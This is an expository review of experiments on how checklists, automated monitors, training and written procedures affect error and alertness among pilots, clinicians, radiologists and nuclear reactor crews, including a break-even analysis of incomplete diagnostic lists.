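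Oddly, the crews with the best ratings for decision-making were also the most likely to shut down the wrong engine. Perhaps the ratings reflected how smoothly a crew worked together, which an automatic checklist could improve even if the crew was looking at the instruments less. If so, an airline that evaluated a new checklist by asking instructors to rate crews could miss the problem.

A common failure with paper checklists is that crews skip an item or the whole checklist. Boorman (2001), who worked for Boeing, noted in *Safety Benefits of Electronic Checklists* that errors like these had played a part in airline accidents, and argued that electronic checklists reduce or eliminate several of them. The NASA results don't contradict this, because a crew can complete every item and still misjudge which engine is failing.

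Aviation Today describes another simulator experiment, which suggests that knowing an aid's limits may not prevent overreliance on it. The researchers reminded pilots that they had five other indicators of an engine fire, but almost all the pilots still shut down an engine when the cockpit's alerting system displayed a false fire message. On a questionnaire afterward, they said that this message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running. A checklist note saying "confirm with other instruments" would therefore have repeated what they already knew.

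### What an automated monitor gains and loses

The cockpit experiments had too few crews to measure the trade-off between the errors automation prevents and those it causes. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes a larger experiment that measured this trade-off, although the 80 participants were students and the task was a simplified imitation of flying. The students used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while watching gauges and a map. They had to press the right button when a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marked point on the map.

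Half of the students had an automated monitor that announced these events and told them what to do. It failed to announce six of the 100 events and gave wrong instructions for another six. The researchers had told the students that the monitor could fail and that the gauges and map were always right.

On average, students with the monitor missed 2.44 of the six unannounced events (41%), while students without it missed 0.18 of the same six (3%). Any response counted as noticing, even a wrong one, so confusion about which button to press doesn't explain the difference.

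The students who used the monitor watched the gauges less carefully than the students who had none, even though they underestimated its reliability. It correctly announced 94% of events, but their average guess was 81%. Blind trust therefore doesn't explain why they watched less carefully.

Even so, students with the monitor did better overall, with 88.7 correct responses out of 100 compared with 83.7. The difference of 5 comes from three parts:

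- On the 88 events where the monitor worked properly, they gained 11.2 correct responses.
- On the six events it didn't announce, they lost 2.3.
- On the six events where it gave wrong instructions, they lost 3.9.

Each unannounced event meant about 0.38 fewer correct responses, and each properly announced one meant about 0.13 more. So one unannounced event canceled the gain from about three announced ones. This comparison treats all the events as equally important, which they wouldn't be in an aircraft. If the monitor announces the routine events but not the dangerous ones, a better total score could accompany a worse safety record.

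The experiment is also evidence against one version of the freed-attention account. If the monitor had spared the students much effort, they should have kept the symbol on the target better than the students without a monitor. They weren't significantly better at it, and they found the whole task just as difficult. A checklist might still free attention in a task that requires people to remember many steps, which this one didn't.

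### Practice with predictable emergencies

Training can also act as a script for pilots. Airline pilots rehearse emergencies in simulators, and they often know which emergency is coming and when. Casner, Geven and Williams tested how well this prepares them by studying 18 active Boeing 747 pilots in a realistic simulator. The Human Factors and Ergonomics Society described the results in *How prepared is your pilot to deal with an emergency?* (2015).

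When the emergencies matched the training versions, all 18 pilots responded correctly to every one. When the researchers presented the same emergencies in circumstances that differed from the training, the pilots often struggled or made critical errors. Geven, an airline pilot, thought that ordinary drills don't give pilots practice in recognizing the different forms an emergency can take. Researchers sometimes call this kind of skill brittle, meaning that it works in the situations people practiced but fails when the details change.

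The comparison shows that the pilots' good performance depended partly on familiar conditions. It can't show that predictable training caused their difficulty with unexpected emergencies, because all the pilots had that kind of training. Such emergencies might be harder however people train for them.

A later experiment in the Netherlands varied the training. Researchers gave 20 airline pilots about half an hour of practice in a simulated light aircraft with two propellers, which most of them didn't know well. Everyone flew 14 short runs with a failed engine or rudder. Ten pilots knew in advance what would fail and practiced each failure several times in a row under nearly the same conditions. The other ten knew only that something would go wrong, and the researchers mixed the order of their failures and varied the timing, the wind and the side of the failure. The researchers assigned most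 of the pilots at random but moved three to balance the groups' experience.

All the pilots then flew a circuit at an unfamiliar airport. During takeoff the right engine gradually lost most of its power, and later the rudder lost most of its effect. Unequal power on the two sides tends to make an aircraft turn and roll, and the controls are less able to resist this as the aircraft slows down. Below about 80 knots, the controls could no longer hold the aircraft level against full power from the good engine. The pilots had practiced flying with unequal power, but not landing with it. They had to work out that they should land fast, or come down steeply with little power.

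| Measure | Varied practice | Predictable practice |
|---|---|---|
| Landed on the runway | 9 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Throttle on the good engine at 80 knots | 19% | 56% |
| Share of the final stage with engine power adjusted to help steer | 46% | 18% |
| Average time to identify the engine failure | 22.0 seconds | 20.5 seconds |
| Average time to identify the rudder failure | 10.9 seconds | 24.1 seconds |
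| Rating of how easy the events were to understand (1 to 5) | 3.95 | 3.10 |

The difference in landings was very large and, despite the small groups, very unlikely to arise by chance (p = 0.002). The differences in throttle setting and understanding were each about 1.3 standard deviations. Four of the pilots with predictable practice lost control in the air. Three pilots in that group responded to the loss of roll control by adding power, which made it worse.

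Neither difference in identification times was statistically significant, and only 12 pilots correctly named the rudder failure. But every pilot said afterward that they had noticed the aircraft becoming harder to control, so the groups seem to have differed mainly in how they interpreted the problem and acted on it.

Varied practice didn't seem to make pilots more alert in general. In a separate surprise test, the airspeed indicator gave false readings, a problem unrelated to unequal power. The varied group took 118 seconds on average to identify the problem and the other group took 136, a difference that could easily be chance. The varied group had probably learned how power, speed and control affect one another, and could apply this to a new situation where those things mattered.

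During practice, the varied group took longer to work out what had gone wrong, so an airline that judged the two programs by how smoothly the sessions went would probably have preferred the predictable one. The researchers tested the pilots soon after practice, so nobody knows how long the advantage of varied practice would have lasted. They also changed several features of the practice at once, so they can't say which one helped.

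The pilots in this experiment differed in how they had trained. They had no checklists and weren't reading a script when the engine failed. In the preflight experiment, the pilots differed in what they had with them during the inspection. The two effects call for different remedies. Removing a checklist won't undo years of predictable drills, and an airline can make its drills less predictable without changing its checklists.

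No experiment described here varied both the type of practice and the use of a checklist. Such an experiment would give half the pilots predictable practice and half varied practice, then have half of each group use a checklist during the surprise test. Varied practice might make a checklist safer if it helps pilots recognize when the steps don't fit. Or pilots might follow the checklist so closely that varied practice hardly improves their performance.

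Real emergencies are also frightening in a way that simulated ones usually aren't. *Line Pilot Performance of Memory Items* points out that an instructor can reset the simulator if a pilot fails, and that a pilot without repeated experience of real danger may perform like a novice. Stress may particularly affect rare tasks, such as finding the common cause of several failures. This is an argument against relying on scripts, but also for having them, because a frightened pilot may be able to follow steps even when unable to reason through the problem.

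Some researchers have therefore tried giving pilots a short script for handling surprise. One version uses the mnemonic COOL: calm down, observe the instruments, outline the problem, and lead by acting on a plan. In a simulator experiment, pilots who had learned it made better decisions in surprising situations than pilots who had not, but they tended to do worse at the actions needed in the first moments, probably because going through the mnemonic distracted them from flying the aircraft. It could still be useful once the aircraft is under control and the pilot has time to consider whether the obvious checklist is the right one.

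## Experiments with medical checklists

*Differential diagnosis checklists reduce diagnostic error differentially* (Kämmer, Schauber and colleagues, 2021) reports an experiment with medical students that varied whether the checklist covered the problem, which none of the pilot experiments did. A differential diagnosis checklist names illnesses to consider as possible explanations for a patient's symptoms.

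Ninety fourth-year students in Berlin each diagnosed six simulated patients with shortness of breath, all played by the same actor in short videos. For each patient, the students could choose from 30 tests, such as a chest X-ray or a recording of the heart, and had to interpret the results themselves. The cases were typical examples of their illnesses but varied in difficulty. Overall, 91% of the students recognized pneumonia, but only 28% recognized ventricular tachycardia, a dangerous heart rhythm.

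The researchers randomly assigned the students to one of three sets of instructions. Thirty students only had to give a final diagnosis. Another 31 got a prompt to write down every diagnosis they considered and rank them before choosing. The remaining 29 got the same prompt and a list of 17 diagnoses. The list came in two versions, each with the right answer for only three of the six patients. The researchers warned these students that the right answer might not be on the list.

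| Condition | Correct final diagnosis | Student wrote down the correct diagnosis as a possibility | Time per case | Confidence (10 to 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No list, no prompt | 49% | not recorded | 2:59 | 59 |
| Prompt only | 53% | 69% | 3:28 | 65 |
| Prompt and list without the answer | 43% | 66% | 4:20 | 68 |
| Prompt and list with the answer | 75% | 89% | 3:52 | 73 |

The gain from 49% to 75% is very unlikely to be chance (p < 0.001), so it is good evidence that a checklist helps when it contains the answer. There is only weak evidence that a checklist does harm when it omits the answer, because the drop from 49% to 43% could easily be chance (p = 0.60).

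If the harm is real, it probably came when students chose a final answer. Students with an incomplete list thought of the correct diagnosis about as often as students with only the prompt (66% and 69%). But when they had thought of it, they seem to have chosen it less often (65% of cases, compared with 77% for the prompt group), assuming that every correct final answer was one the student had written down.

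The list of diagnoses didn't make students investigate less. Students in every condition ordered between 22 and 24 tests on average, and the tests were about equally relevant. The preflight pilots, by contrast, made few or no checks beyond their list. But the students could see a menu of all 30 tests, which worked as a second checklist, so the list of diagnoses could do little to narrow what they looked at.

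Having a list also raised students' confidence by about 10 points, after adjusting for case difficulty and whether the diagnosis was right. The increase was about the same whether or not the correct diagnosis was on the list. On a real ward, a junior doctor who is more confident in a wrong diagnosis might be slower to ask a senior colleague for help.

### How complete a list has to be

These results make it possible to estimate how much coverage a list needs before it does more good than harm. Suppose the list raises the chance of a correct diagnosis by *g* when the answer is on it and lowers it by *l* when it isn't. If the answer is on the list for a share *c* of patients, the average effect is

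*cg* − (1 − *c*)*l*

The average gain is positive when *c* is greater than *l*/(*g* + *l*). With a gain of 26 points and a loss of 6, the break-even coverage is 6/32, or about 19%. A list that included the right answer for only one patient in four would still increase the number of correct diagnoses. At 90% coverage, the average gain would be 0.9 × 26 − 0.1 × 6, or about 23 points.

The result depends on which figures go into the formula:

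| Figures used | Gain | Loss | Break-even coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averages, compared with no list and no prompt | 26 points | 6 points | 19% |
| The same comparison, adjusted for case difficulty | 23 | 3 | 12% |
| Averages, compared with the prompt alone | 22 | 10 | 31% |
| Smallest gain and largest loss in the 95% confidence intervals | 11 | 15 | 58% |

The comparison with the prompt group best isolates the effect of the list, since the two groups' instructions were otherwise the same. The last row is deliberately pessimistic. The interval for the loss includes a gain of 9 points at its optimistic end, and in that case even an incomplete list would help.

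The formula assumes that the gain and loss stay the same as coverage changes, which is doubtful. The list in the experiment included the correct diagnosis half the time, and the students had been warned about this. Doctors whose list includes it 95% of the time might stop thinking beyond the list, and the loss on the other 5% would grow. But the loss could not exceed 49 percentage points, because students without a list were right only 49% of the time. Even if an incomplete list made them miss every unlisted diagnosis, the break-even coverage would be 49/(26 + 49), or 65%.

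The formula also treats all errors as equally harmful. If missing an unlisted illness does *w* times as much harm as missing a listed one, the break-even coverage becomes *wl*/(*g* + *wl*). With the original gain and loss and an invented *w* of 10, break-even coverage rises from 19% to 70%. This matters because a list's author may leave out rare but deadly illnesses.

On the other hand, doctors would often miss a rare illness even without a list, so a list that omits it can't prevent many correct diagnoses. The experiment couldn't show this, because it used the same six illnesses as both the listed and the unlisted ones. The calculation also leaves out time. Students with an incomplete list took 81 seconds longer per case than students with no list or prompt, which could matter in an emergency.

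The 19% figure doesn't apply to runbooks, because a runbook contains actions, while a list of diagnoses contains possible answers. The formula still applies to runbooks if someone can measure the gain and the loss.

### Missing the second abnormality

When a patient has two things wrong, finding one makes a radiologist more likely to miss the other. Radiologists call this satisfaction of search. Adamo, Gereke and colleagues (2021) write in their review *From "satisfaction of search" to "subsequent search misses"* that it can account for up to a third of certain kinds of reading errors.

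The name comes from the 1960s idea that radiologists stop looking once they have found something, but that probably isn't the main reason they miss a second abnormality. In one eye-tracking study that Adamo and colleagues describe, radiologists had looked at about 90% of the abnormalities they missed. The first finding may instead lead them to look for similar things, or use up attention and memory they need to recognize the second.

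A checklist seems like a natural remedy because it prompts the radiologist to check the heart and bones after finding something in the lungs. Berbaum, Franken and colleagues (2006) tested one in *Can a Checklist Reduce SOS Errors in Chest Radiography?* Twenty observers read 57 chest X-rays twice, once with a simulated nodule added and once without. About half of the X-rays had real abnormalities. If the nodule caused satisfaction of search, the observers should have been worse at detecting the real abnormalities when the nodule was present.

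With the checklist, they weren't, but they did worse overall than the observers in an earlier experiment, *Role of faulty decision making in the satisfaction of search effect*, who had described aloud what they were looking at. On a detection scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the checklist group scored 0.68 and the talking group 0.75. The scores come from two separate experiments, and neither group was reading X-rays in the usual way, so they don't show that the checklist made radiologists worse than they normally are. The researchers suggested that talking aloud fitted each observer's own way of searching, while the checklist imposed a different one.

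The observers also had to turn away from the image to use the checklist. In *The Influence of a Vocalized Checklist on Detection of Multiple Abnormalities*, Berbaum, Krupinski and colleagues (2016) removed this problem by having 20 radiologists use a spoken checklist. Adding a nodule still made them considerably more reluctant to report other abnormalities. In signal detection theory, this reluctance is a bias separate from perception, so a radiologist might see a faint shadow as before but now decide it isn't worth reporting.

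Students may benefit more from a checklist because they have no routine for it to disrupt. Kok, Abed and Robben (2017), in *Does the Use of a Checklist Help Medical Students*, randomly assigned 40 students to read 18 chest X-rays with or without a checklist. The checklist went through the parts of the chest, listing common pitfalls and commonly missed diagnoses for each. On the 13 X-rays with several abnormalities, students with the checklist found 50.1% of the abnormalities and students without it found 41.9%, a difference of about one abnormality for every four X-rays. The two groups showed no clear difference on the few X-rays with one abnormality or none.

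Seven of the 20 students who used the checklist thought it was incomplete, and some worried that it could mislead them. For instance, an item about rib fractures might make a student forget other rib diseases. Kok and colleagues didn't report separate results for abnormalities on and off the list, so it's unclear whether this happened.

Perhaps a checklist could end with a reminder to look for anything else. Nartker, Alaoui-Soce and Wolfe (2020) tried something similar in *Visual search errors are persistent in a laboratory analog*. They studied incidental findings, which are abnormalities unrelated to the reason for a scan. Their volunteers, who weren't radiologists, memorized three specific pictures and three categories, such as animals or hats, then searched displays of objects for any of them. The pictures represented the suspected illness and the categories everything else a radiologist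 should report.

In the ordinary version of the task, volunteers missed about 30% of the objects from the categories. Occasional reminders of what those objects looked like didn't help. Volunteers still missed 35% of them when asked about the pictures first and then separately about the categories. They spent only about a second on the second question, apparently because they felt they had already searched.

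Misses fell to about 18% when volunteers had to click "yes" or "no" for each of the six targets. This version took 8.5 seconds per display, compared with about three seconds for the two-question version. Each version had only about a dozen volunteers, but the results suggest that a vague final question does little, even when people know what it refers to. Naming each target worked better, but the author of a checklist can name only the problems they foresee.

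### Report templates

Many radiologists now fill in a template instead of writing a report in their own words. In *Effect of Reporting Mode and Clinical Experience on Radiologists' Gaze*, Khoobi, von der Stueck and colleagues (2025) tracked the eyes of eight doctors and students doing this. Each person read the same 35 chest X-rays using three ways of reporting, at least two weeks apart. The researchers used kappa to measure agreement with an expert panel, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

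| Report | Agreement with experts (kappa) | Time per X-ray | Eye movements over the X-ray |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free text | 0.58 | 88 seconds | 205 |
| Empty template | 0.60 | 37 seconds | 123 |
| Template filled in by AI | 0.71 | 25 seconds | 97 |

The template more than halved the time without reducing accuracy. Much of the saving came from readers writing less. They may also have examined the X-rays less thoroughly, though the fall in eye movements with the empty template wasn't statistically significant on its own.

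This experiment couldn't have detected whether the template made readers miss more problems outside it, because the researchers scored only the findings it listed, such as an enlarged heart or fluid around the lungs. A reader who overlooked a broken rib would have lost no points. The empty template also started with every finding set to "none" or "normal", so a reader who changed nothing would have submitted a report with no abnormalities.

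In 2009, Johnson, Chen and colleagues published *Cohort study of structured reporting compared with conventional dictation*, a study of trainee radiologists reporting brain scans of patients with suspected strokes. Some of the trainees switched from dictation to software that had them choose standard phrases from menus. The scoring criteria came from a survey of 85 clinical faculty members, not from the software's template. According to *Radiology residents score lower using structured reports*, on the radiology news site AuntMinnie, accuracy fell by 2.8 points out of 100 after the switch, and completeness fell by 17.4.

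This could mean that templates make people leave things out, or that this software was awkward to use. A trainee may also have noticed something and found no convenient menu entry for it. In that case, the template would have affected what the trainee reported more than what they noticed.

### Checklists for emergencies

Checklists have shown some of their largest benefits in emergencies. Arriaga, Bader, Wong and colleagues (2013), in *Simulation-based trial of surgical-crisis checklists*, had 17 operating-room teams manage 106 simulated crises, such as cardiac arrest and severe bleeding. Each team had checklists for a randomly chosen half of its crises. Teams missed 6% of the critical steps with checklists and 23% without them, and every team did better with them.

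An Australian trial called TEMPIST found a similar benefit (Hall, Robertson and colleagues, 2020, *Do cognitive aids reduce error rates in resuscitation team performance?*). Twenty-one teams of doctors and nurses each managed four simulated emergencies, two of them with a handbook of step-by-step instructions. The emergencies were a newborn who needed resuscitation, a child with a prolonged seizure, an adult in cardiac arrest, and an overdose of antidepressants.

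The researchers scored 15 key tasks in each emergency. Teams made errors on 38.9% of the tasks without the handbook. The statistical model put the error rate with the handbook at 17.9%, a reduction of 54%. The teams without the handbook could still look up the official guidelines on a phone or computer, so having the instructions in a form they could use under pressure must account for much of the benefit.

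Neither trial tested what happens when the right checklist is missing or the team has the wrong one. A German trial came closer, by accident. In *Simulation-based randomized trial of medical emergency cognitive aids*, Sellmann, Alchab and colleagues (2022) had 80 teams of doctors each manage three simulated emergencies. Half of the teams got a folder with instructions for ten kinds of emergency and had to pick the right ones. This is what happened in their 120 simulations:

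- In 63, the team used the right instructions.
- In 41, the team didn't use the folder.
- In 5, the team chose the wrong instructions.
- In 11, a tutor had to intervene, so the researchers excluded the simulation from their analysis of how the folder was used.

Having the folder reduced failures on critical steps by 9 percentage points overall. When teams used the right instructions, they failed on 43% of the steps, compared with 60% for teams without a folder. Only ten teams worked through the instructions from beginning to end. They got more than 90% of the steps right, but they may have been better teams to begin with.

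The teams with the wrong instructions did worse than teams with none, mostly because they had misread the patient's heart rhythm. The scoring rules gave zero points to any team that used the wrong instructions, so these low scores aren't direct evidence of harm. Without a folder, the teams might still have misread the rhythm and given the wrong treatment from memory. To measure the harm, researchers would have to hand out the wrong instructions at random, much as Kämmer and colleagues did with their lists.

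The five cases do illustrate a difficulty with emergency procedures, since a team has to interpret the situation before it can choose one. If the team is wrong about the kind of cardiac arrest, a checklist can't correct the mistake unless one of its first steps is to check which kind it is.

### What the scores leave out

The 15 key tasks in TEMPIST came from the same guidelines that the researchers had rewritten to make the handbook. This is a reasonable way to test whether a handbook helps people follow guidelines, but it can't show whether people became less alert to other things.

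Suppose the patient's oxygen tube has also come loose, and neither the handbook nor the scoring sheet mentions it. To use invented numbers, 20% of teams without the handbook might miss the loose tube, compared with 60% of teams with the handbook. The measured error rate would still fall from 38.9% to 17.9%, just as it would if the handbook had helped every team notice the tube.

Scoring only the listed steps sets coverage, *c*, to 100% in the break-even formula. The term (1 − *c*)*l* is then zero, so the trial measures only *g*. Adding more teams would make the estimate of *g* more precise but provide no information about *l*.

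Scoring teams on listed steps can also count a sensible departure from the list as a mistake. In TEMPIST, doing the tasks in the wrong sequence counted as an error. That's often fair, since a delayed shock can kill a patient in cardiac arrest. But if an alert team had paused the sequence to deal with an unlisted problem, it could have lost points.

Researchers can avoid some of these problems by measuring patient outcomes. Death rates include deaths from problems that aren't on the checklist, so comparing them captures any increase in those deaths. Dryver, Olsson de Capretz and colleagues (2023), in *Clinical use of an emergency manual by resuscitation teams*, describe strong international evidence that the World Health Organization's surgical checklist reduces deaths and complications in general surgery. If that checklist also makes surgical teams less alert to some problems, its benefits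 apparently outweigh the harm.

Results elsewhere are less consistent. Sellmann and colleagues cite a program in Brazilian intensive care units that combined daily checklists with goal-setting and reminders but didn't reduce deaths in hospital. Death rates can't show whether such a program had no effect or prevented some errors while causing as many others.

Another approach is to have experts judge everything a team did, as Dryver and colleagues planned to do in a Swedish emergency department. The team would first make its own plan and then go through a digital checklist for anything it had missed. Three specialists would grade the treatments and tests in 50 cases as appropriate, neutral or unnecessary, without knowing which ones the checklist had prompted. This could show whether the checklist leads doctors to do too much. But the main measure covers only actions the team took, so it wouldn't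 count an unlisted problem that the whole team overlooked.

In *Development and validation of a checklist*, eight medical physicists checked computer-generated radiotherapy plans, some containing deliberate errors. They caught 27 of 40 errors (68%) without a checklist and 35 of 40 (88%) with one, but they always used the checklist second, so practice may explain some of the improvement. These totals would reflect reduced alertness to unlisted problems only if the checklist left out some of the planted errors. Even then, a large gain on the listed errors could hide a loss on the others.

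## Simulated emergencies in nuclear control rooms

Researchers who study nuclear control rooms have often simulated emergencies that the written procedures don't fully cover and recorded how crews deal with the gaps, whereas trials of medical checklists mostly score the steps on the list. Reactor operators are useful to study because they train extensively on their emergency procedures and have to open them as soon as an emergency begins.

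### Procedures that don't require a diagnosis

The accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania shaped these procedures. On March 28, 1979, a relief valve stuck open, and the reactor's cooling water escaped through it for more than two hours. The valve was on the pressurizer, a tank that keeps the cooling water under enough pressure to stop it from boiling. The water level in the tank rose even though the reactor was losing water. The operators had been trained to keep the tank from filling up, so they cut back the emergency water supply, and about half of the core melted.

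At the time, each emergency procedure covered one kind of accident, so operators had to identify the accident before they could choose a procedure. *Operators' Autonomous Decisions During Emergencies* (Massaiu, 2016) quotes Edward Frederick, one of the Three Mile Island operators, as saying later that no operator should ever face a situation that an engineer hasn't already analyzed.

The industry responded with symptom-based procedures, which start from the instrument readings. If pressure is too low, for example, the crew adds water, whatever the cause. The Westinghouse Owners Group, which maintains the procedures for most of the world's pressurized water reactors, defines diagnosis as finding the right guidance for the plant's present state, with no need to identify what went wrong.

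In the control room, one operator reads out each step and the others check the instruments. If a reading is as expected, the crew goes on to the next step. If not, a second column gives another action or directs the crew to a different procedure. Meanwhile, someone tracks a few critical safety functions, such as cooling the core and carrying heat away from the reactor, on a color scale that runs from green to red. The procedures cover a very large number of possible accidents because those accidents threaten the same few functions, but this also means a crew can keep the core cool without finding the underlying fault, such as a broken valve.

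In *An Empirical Investigation of Operator Performance in Cognitively Demanding Simulated Emergencies*, Roth, Mumaw and Lewis (1994) describe three views of what such procedures are for. Massaiu adds what each view implies when a crew has had to go beyond the steps.

| What the procedures provide | The operator's job | Response when a crew goes beyond the steps |
|---|---|---|
| Complete guidance for every emergency | Read the instruments and carry out the steps | Rewrite the procedure to cover the situation |
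| Enough guidance to protect the core | Carry out the steps, even if this is sometimes slow | Retrain the crew to follow the steps more closely |
| Support that needs the operator's judgment | Fit the steps to the situation, knowing their purpose | Train crews to make such decisions well |

Some people think the procedures need only protect the reactor core, and they worry that a crew acting on its own ideas will endanger it by mistake. Others think crews need judgment to use the procedures, and worry that a crew trained only to follow steps will not know what to do about a problem the steps don't cover.

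### Finding a leak with one line of guidance

Roth and colleagues studied how much crews still had to work out for themselves by running two kinds of emergency on the training simulators of two plants. The plants used different versions of each emergency. Up to 11 crews of four or five people took part at each plant, and the researchers analyzed 38 cases.

In one emergency, valves leaked between the high-pressure main cooling system and a low-pressure system that removes heat after a shutdown. A relief valve in the low-pressure system opened and sent radioactive water to a tank inside the containment building, the sealed structure around the reactor. The tank burst and set off the radiation alarms there, as an ordinary leak inside the building would have, so the crew ended up in the procedure for an ordinary leak. Later, a pipe in the low-pressure system broke in the auxiliary building, outside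 containment.

At the first plant, the procedure for an ordinary leak didn't lead to the procedure for this unusual kind. Its one relevant step was to identify and isolate the leakage, with no details of how to do so.

One crew's conversation shows how much work that step involved. Just before the reactor shut down at 11:12, an alarm sounded for high pressure in the low-pressure system, but the crew missed it among the other alarms. At 11:21 the operator leading the procedure pointed out radiation alarms in both buildings and asked everyone to remember them when they looked for the leak.

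The crew reached the step about 20 minutes later, got out the plant diagrams, and went through everything that could drain into the burst tank. They first suspected the seals on the main pumps. Before they closed the valves there, the leader asked what harm it could do, and the others could think of none. Pressure kept falling afterward, so the seals weren't the source.

They then looked at the printed alarm log and found the one they had missed. The leader realized that a problem in the low-pressure system could explain the radiation in both buildings. Another operator suggested that water was flowing backward through check valves, which are supposed to let it flow only one way. The crew made sure they didn't currently need the pump on that line, and a senior supervisor went to tell a manager that they wanted to isolate it. The session ended at 11:59.

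Here is how the 11 crews at this plant did:

| What the crew did | Number of crews |
|---|---|
| Noticed the early alarm | 5 |
| Ended with one explanation for the radiation in both buildings | 8 |
| Considered isolating the suspect pipes | 10 |
| Isolated them without delay | 6 |

Noticing the alarm helped crews spot abnormal readings in the low-pressure system. All five crews that noticed it checked the system's gauges and saw the readings, whereas five of the other six crews missed them. But the procedure probably wasn't why the six crews missed the alarm, which came seconds before the shutdown, along with many others.

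The procedure more clearly affected what crews were willing to do. Four crews thought of isolating the pipes but waited, and three of those said they did so because they lacked guidance from the procedures. Waiting wasn't necessarily wrong, since isolating the pipes meant disabling part of an emergency cooling system during a leak.

An earlier, smaller study described by Roth and colleagues gives more reason to suspect that the steps take up attention. Crews of training instructors tried to work out what was happening, but mostly when the procedure demanded little of them. A computer program that imitated an operator's reasoning, and wasn't tied to the procedures in the same way, detected problems sooner than the crews did. That comparison isn't strong evidence, because a program differs from a person in so many ways. The timing of the crews' thinking is more informative, though only one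 crew handled each emergency.

### Reaching the right step at the wrong time

At the second plant, the ordinary leak procedure did link to the right procedure, but a crew could follow the link only if there was radiation in the auxiliary building when they reached a particular step. Six of the nine crews reached that step before any radiation had reached the building. Two others had already moved to a different procedure and never reached the step. Under the rules, none of these eight crews had a reason to go back and check, although three of them opened the right procedure anyway.

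Another crew got stuck in a loop. Pressure was rising slightly, so the procedure had them turn off some pumps. Pressure then fell, which sent them back to the beginning, where they turned the pumps on again. The pumps could just keep up with the leak, so this could have continued indefinitely. On the second pass, the crew's technical adviser, a position the industry created after Three Mile Island, suggested leaving the pumps off. Pressure would then be falling when they reached the step that had sent them around the loop, and they could get past it.

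These problems would be hard to prevent by revising a procedure. A writer could add instructions to the vague step about isolating a leak, but the missed link depended on whether a crew reached a step before or after a tank overflowed. Roth and colleagues doubt that anyone could anticipate every such sequence.

The crews at the second plant often noticed when expected signs were missing. Five of the nine realized early on that they didn't have an ordinary leak, because the containment building showed less radiation and humidity than they expected from how fast they were losing water. The procedures didn't include a step for making this comparison.

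The procedure helped one crew that did poorly at finding the leaks. The crew stopped a pump, as a later step required. When the pressure in the low-pressure system didn't fall as an operator expected, the crew finally realized that something was wrong there.

### Permission that crews didn't use

In the other emergency, the plant lost the water supply to its steam generators, which carry heat away from the reactor. While trying to restore it, the crew had to open and close a relief valve on the pressurizer. The valve then leaked, although its indicator showed it as closed. As at Three Mile Island, the water level in the pressurizer rose while the pressure fell. The procedure did not cover the leak, but five of the eight crews at the first plant worked out that steam was escaping from the pressurizer.

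The crews also had to decide whether to use safety injection, which pumps emergency water into the reactor. An earlier step had them block its automatic start, with a caution that they might have to start it by hand "if conditions degrade."

Conditions did degrade, with the water-level reading for the reactor vessel falling below 90% in at least four cases and to 76% in one. Six crews discussed using safety injection, but only one decided to, and it delayed. Six of the eight crews said afterward they had believed they couldn't act until the plant met an explicit criterion, such as a vessel reading of 40%. None of them had brought up the caution while deciding, and even when an instructor pointed it out later, they didn't think it had applied.

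Holding back may have been right, since safety injection could have delayed the return of normal heat removal. But few crews weighed these two dangers against each other, because most thought the decision wasn't theirs. Even when a line in a procedure lets operators use their judgment, they may therefore rarely do so if years of training have taught them to wait until a criterion is met.

Crews followed the procedures less literally at the second plant, where they restored the water supply by an unusual route and then had to return to an earlier procedure. Some of its steps would have cut off the water again, and most crews recognized that they shouldn't follow them. Their training and the background documents had prepared them to use judgment here. It may also be easier to refuse a step that would obviously undo an hour's work than to take an action that no step requires.

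One crew in each of the four scenarios failed to identify the source of the problem, for a total of 4 of the 38 cases, or about 10%. With so few cases, the underlying rate could plausibly be from 3% to 25%. These crews would still have kept the plant safe, because the procedures would eventually have led them to protect the core.

That supports the view that procedures need only protect the core. But before operators reached those steps, the plant would have lost a large amount of cooling water in the leak scenarios, and the vessel reading would have fallen below 40% in the scenario with the blocked safety system.

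All of the crews had procedures, so the 10% doesn't measure any harm that procedures do. Crews without them might have failed far more often.

### Palo Verde and the Halden simulator

A real emergency had raised the same problem a year earlier. In a steam generator, radioactive water from the reactor flows through thin tubes and heats clean water outside them. On March 14, 1993, a tube ruptured at the Palo Verde plant in Arizona. Under the procedure, operators identified a rupture by checking whether the radiation monitors were in alarm. Massaiu recounts that the crew reached that check twice, and both times the monitors were not in alarm.

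The crew's training had emphasized strict compliance, which reinforced their decision not to repeat the steps that checked for a rupture. They realized there was a rupture anyway, but needed a procedure that would let them act on it. They entered a more general procedure for restoring safety functions, which gave them another chance to make the diagnosis, and by then the monitors were indicating the rupture.

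Researchers at Halden in Norway based a scenario on this event and ran it with 14 Swedish crews in a full-scale simulator of a reactor control room. Nine crews left the prescribed path to reach the procedure for a ruptured tube. In this scenario and another difficult one, most of the crews that made their own decisions succeeded, while the crews that followed the procedures exactly typically ran out of time.

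Many of the specialists who tried to predict the crews' behavior assumed that the crews would follow the procedures strictly. Some people attributed the result to a relaxed Swedish attitude to procedures. *The U.S. HRA Empirical Study* (Forester, Liao and colleagues, 2016) reports a similar concern, that findings from European crews might not apply to American ones.

The Halden researchers then brought in five crews from three US plants, where strict adherence to procedures is the norm. One scenario was another leak outside containment, but this time no action in the procedures could stop it. Massaiu lists 13 things the crews could do beyond the written steps, such as sending someone to look for water or trying a valve again. Three crews did 11 or 12 of them. Of the other two, one did three and one did only one, and neither went beyond the procedure to try to find or isolate the leak. One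 of these two crews came from the same plant as two of the crews that searched hard, so the plant's rules can't fully explain the difference.

Some of the strict crews' difficulties were mundane. One crew wanted to switch off heaters that were working against its efforts, and paged back and forth through the procedures looking for a justification. Other crews simply switched them off. In another case, a crew followed a step that required sending a worker to measure radiation near the steam generators. The worker phoned back to ask the crew to open some sampling valves. The crew waited for the procedure to call for this, then forgot, and never got the measurement.

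The two strictest crews also did worst in a scenario where the plant lost its normal means of removing heat. They spent 137 and 118 minutes cooling the reactor with emergency injection, compared with 57 to 96 minutes for the others. Only these two crews cooled the reactor too much, which put stress on its vessel. With only five crews, though, the two strictest would come last by chance one time in ten.

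In a study of six more Swedish crews, researchers counted every off-script action. About 60% of these actions had a positive effect on the plant. The poor ones came mainly from gaps in engineering knowledge and unfamiliarity with how the plant behaves in unusual conditions. Massaiu suggests that training contributes to these weaknesses, because simulator sessions usually cover only the first hour or so of an accident, when procedures are still detailed.

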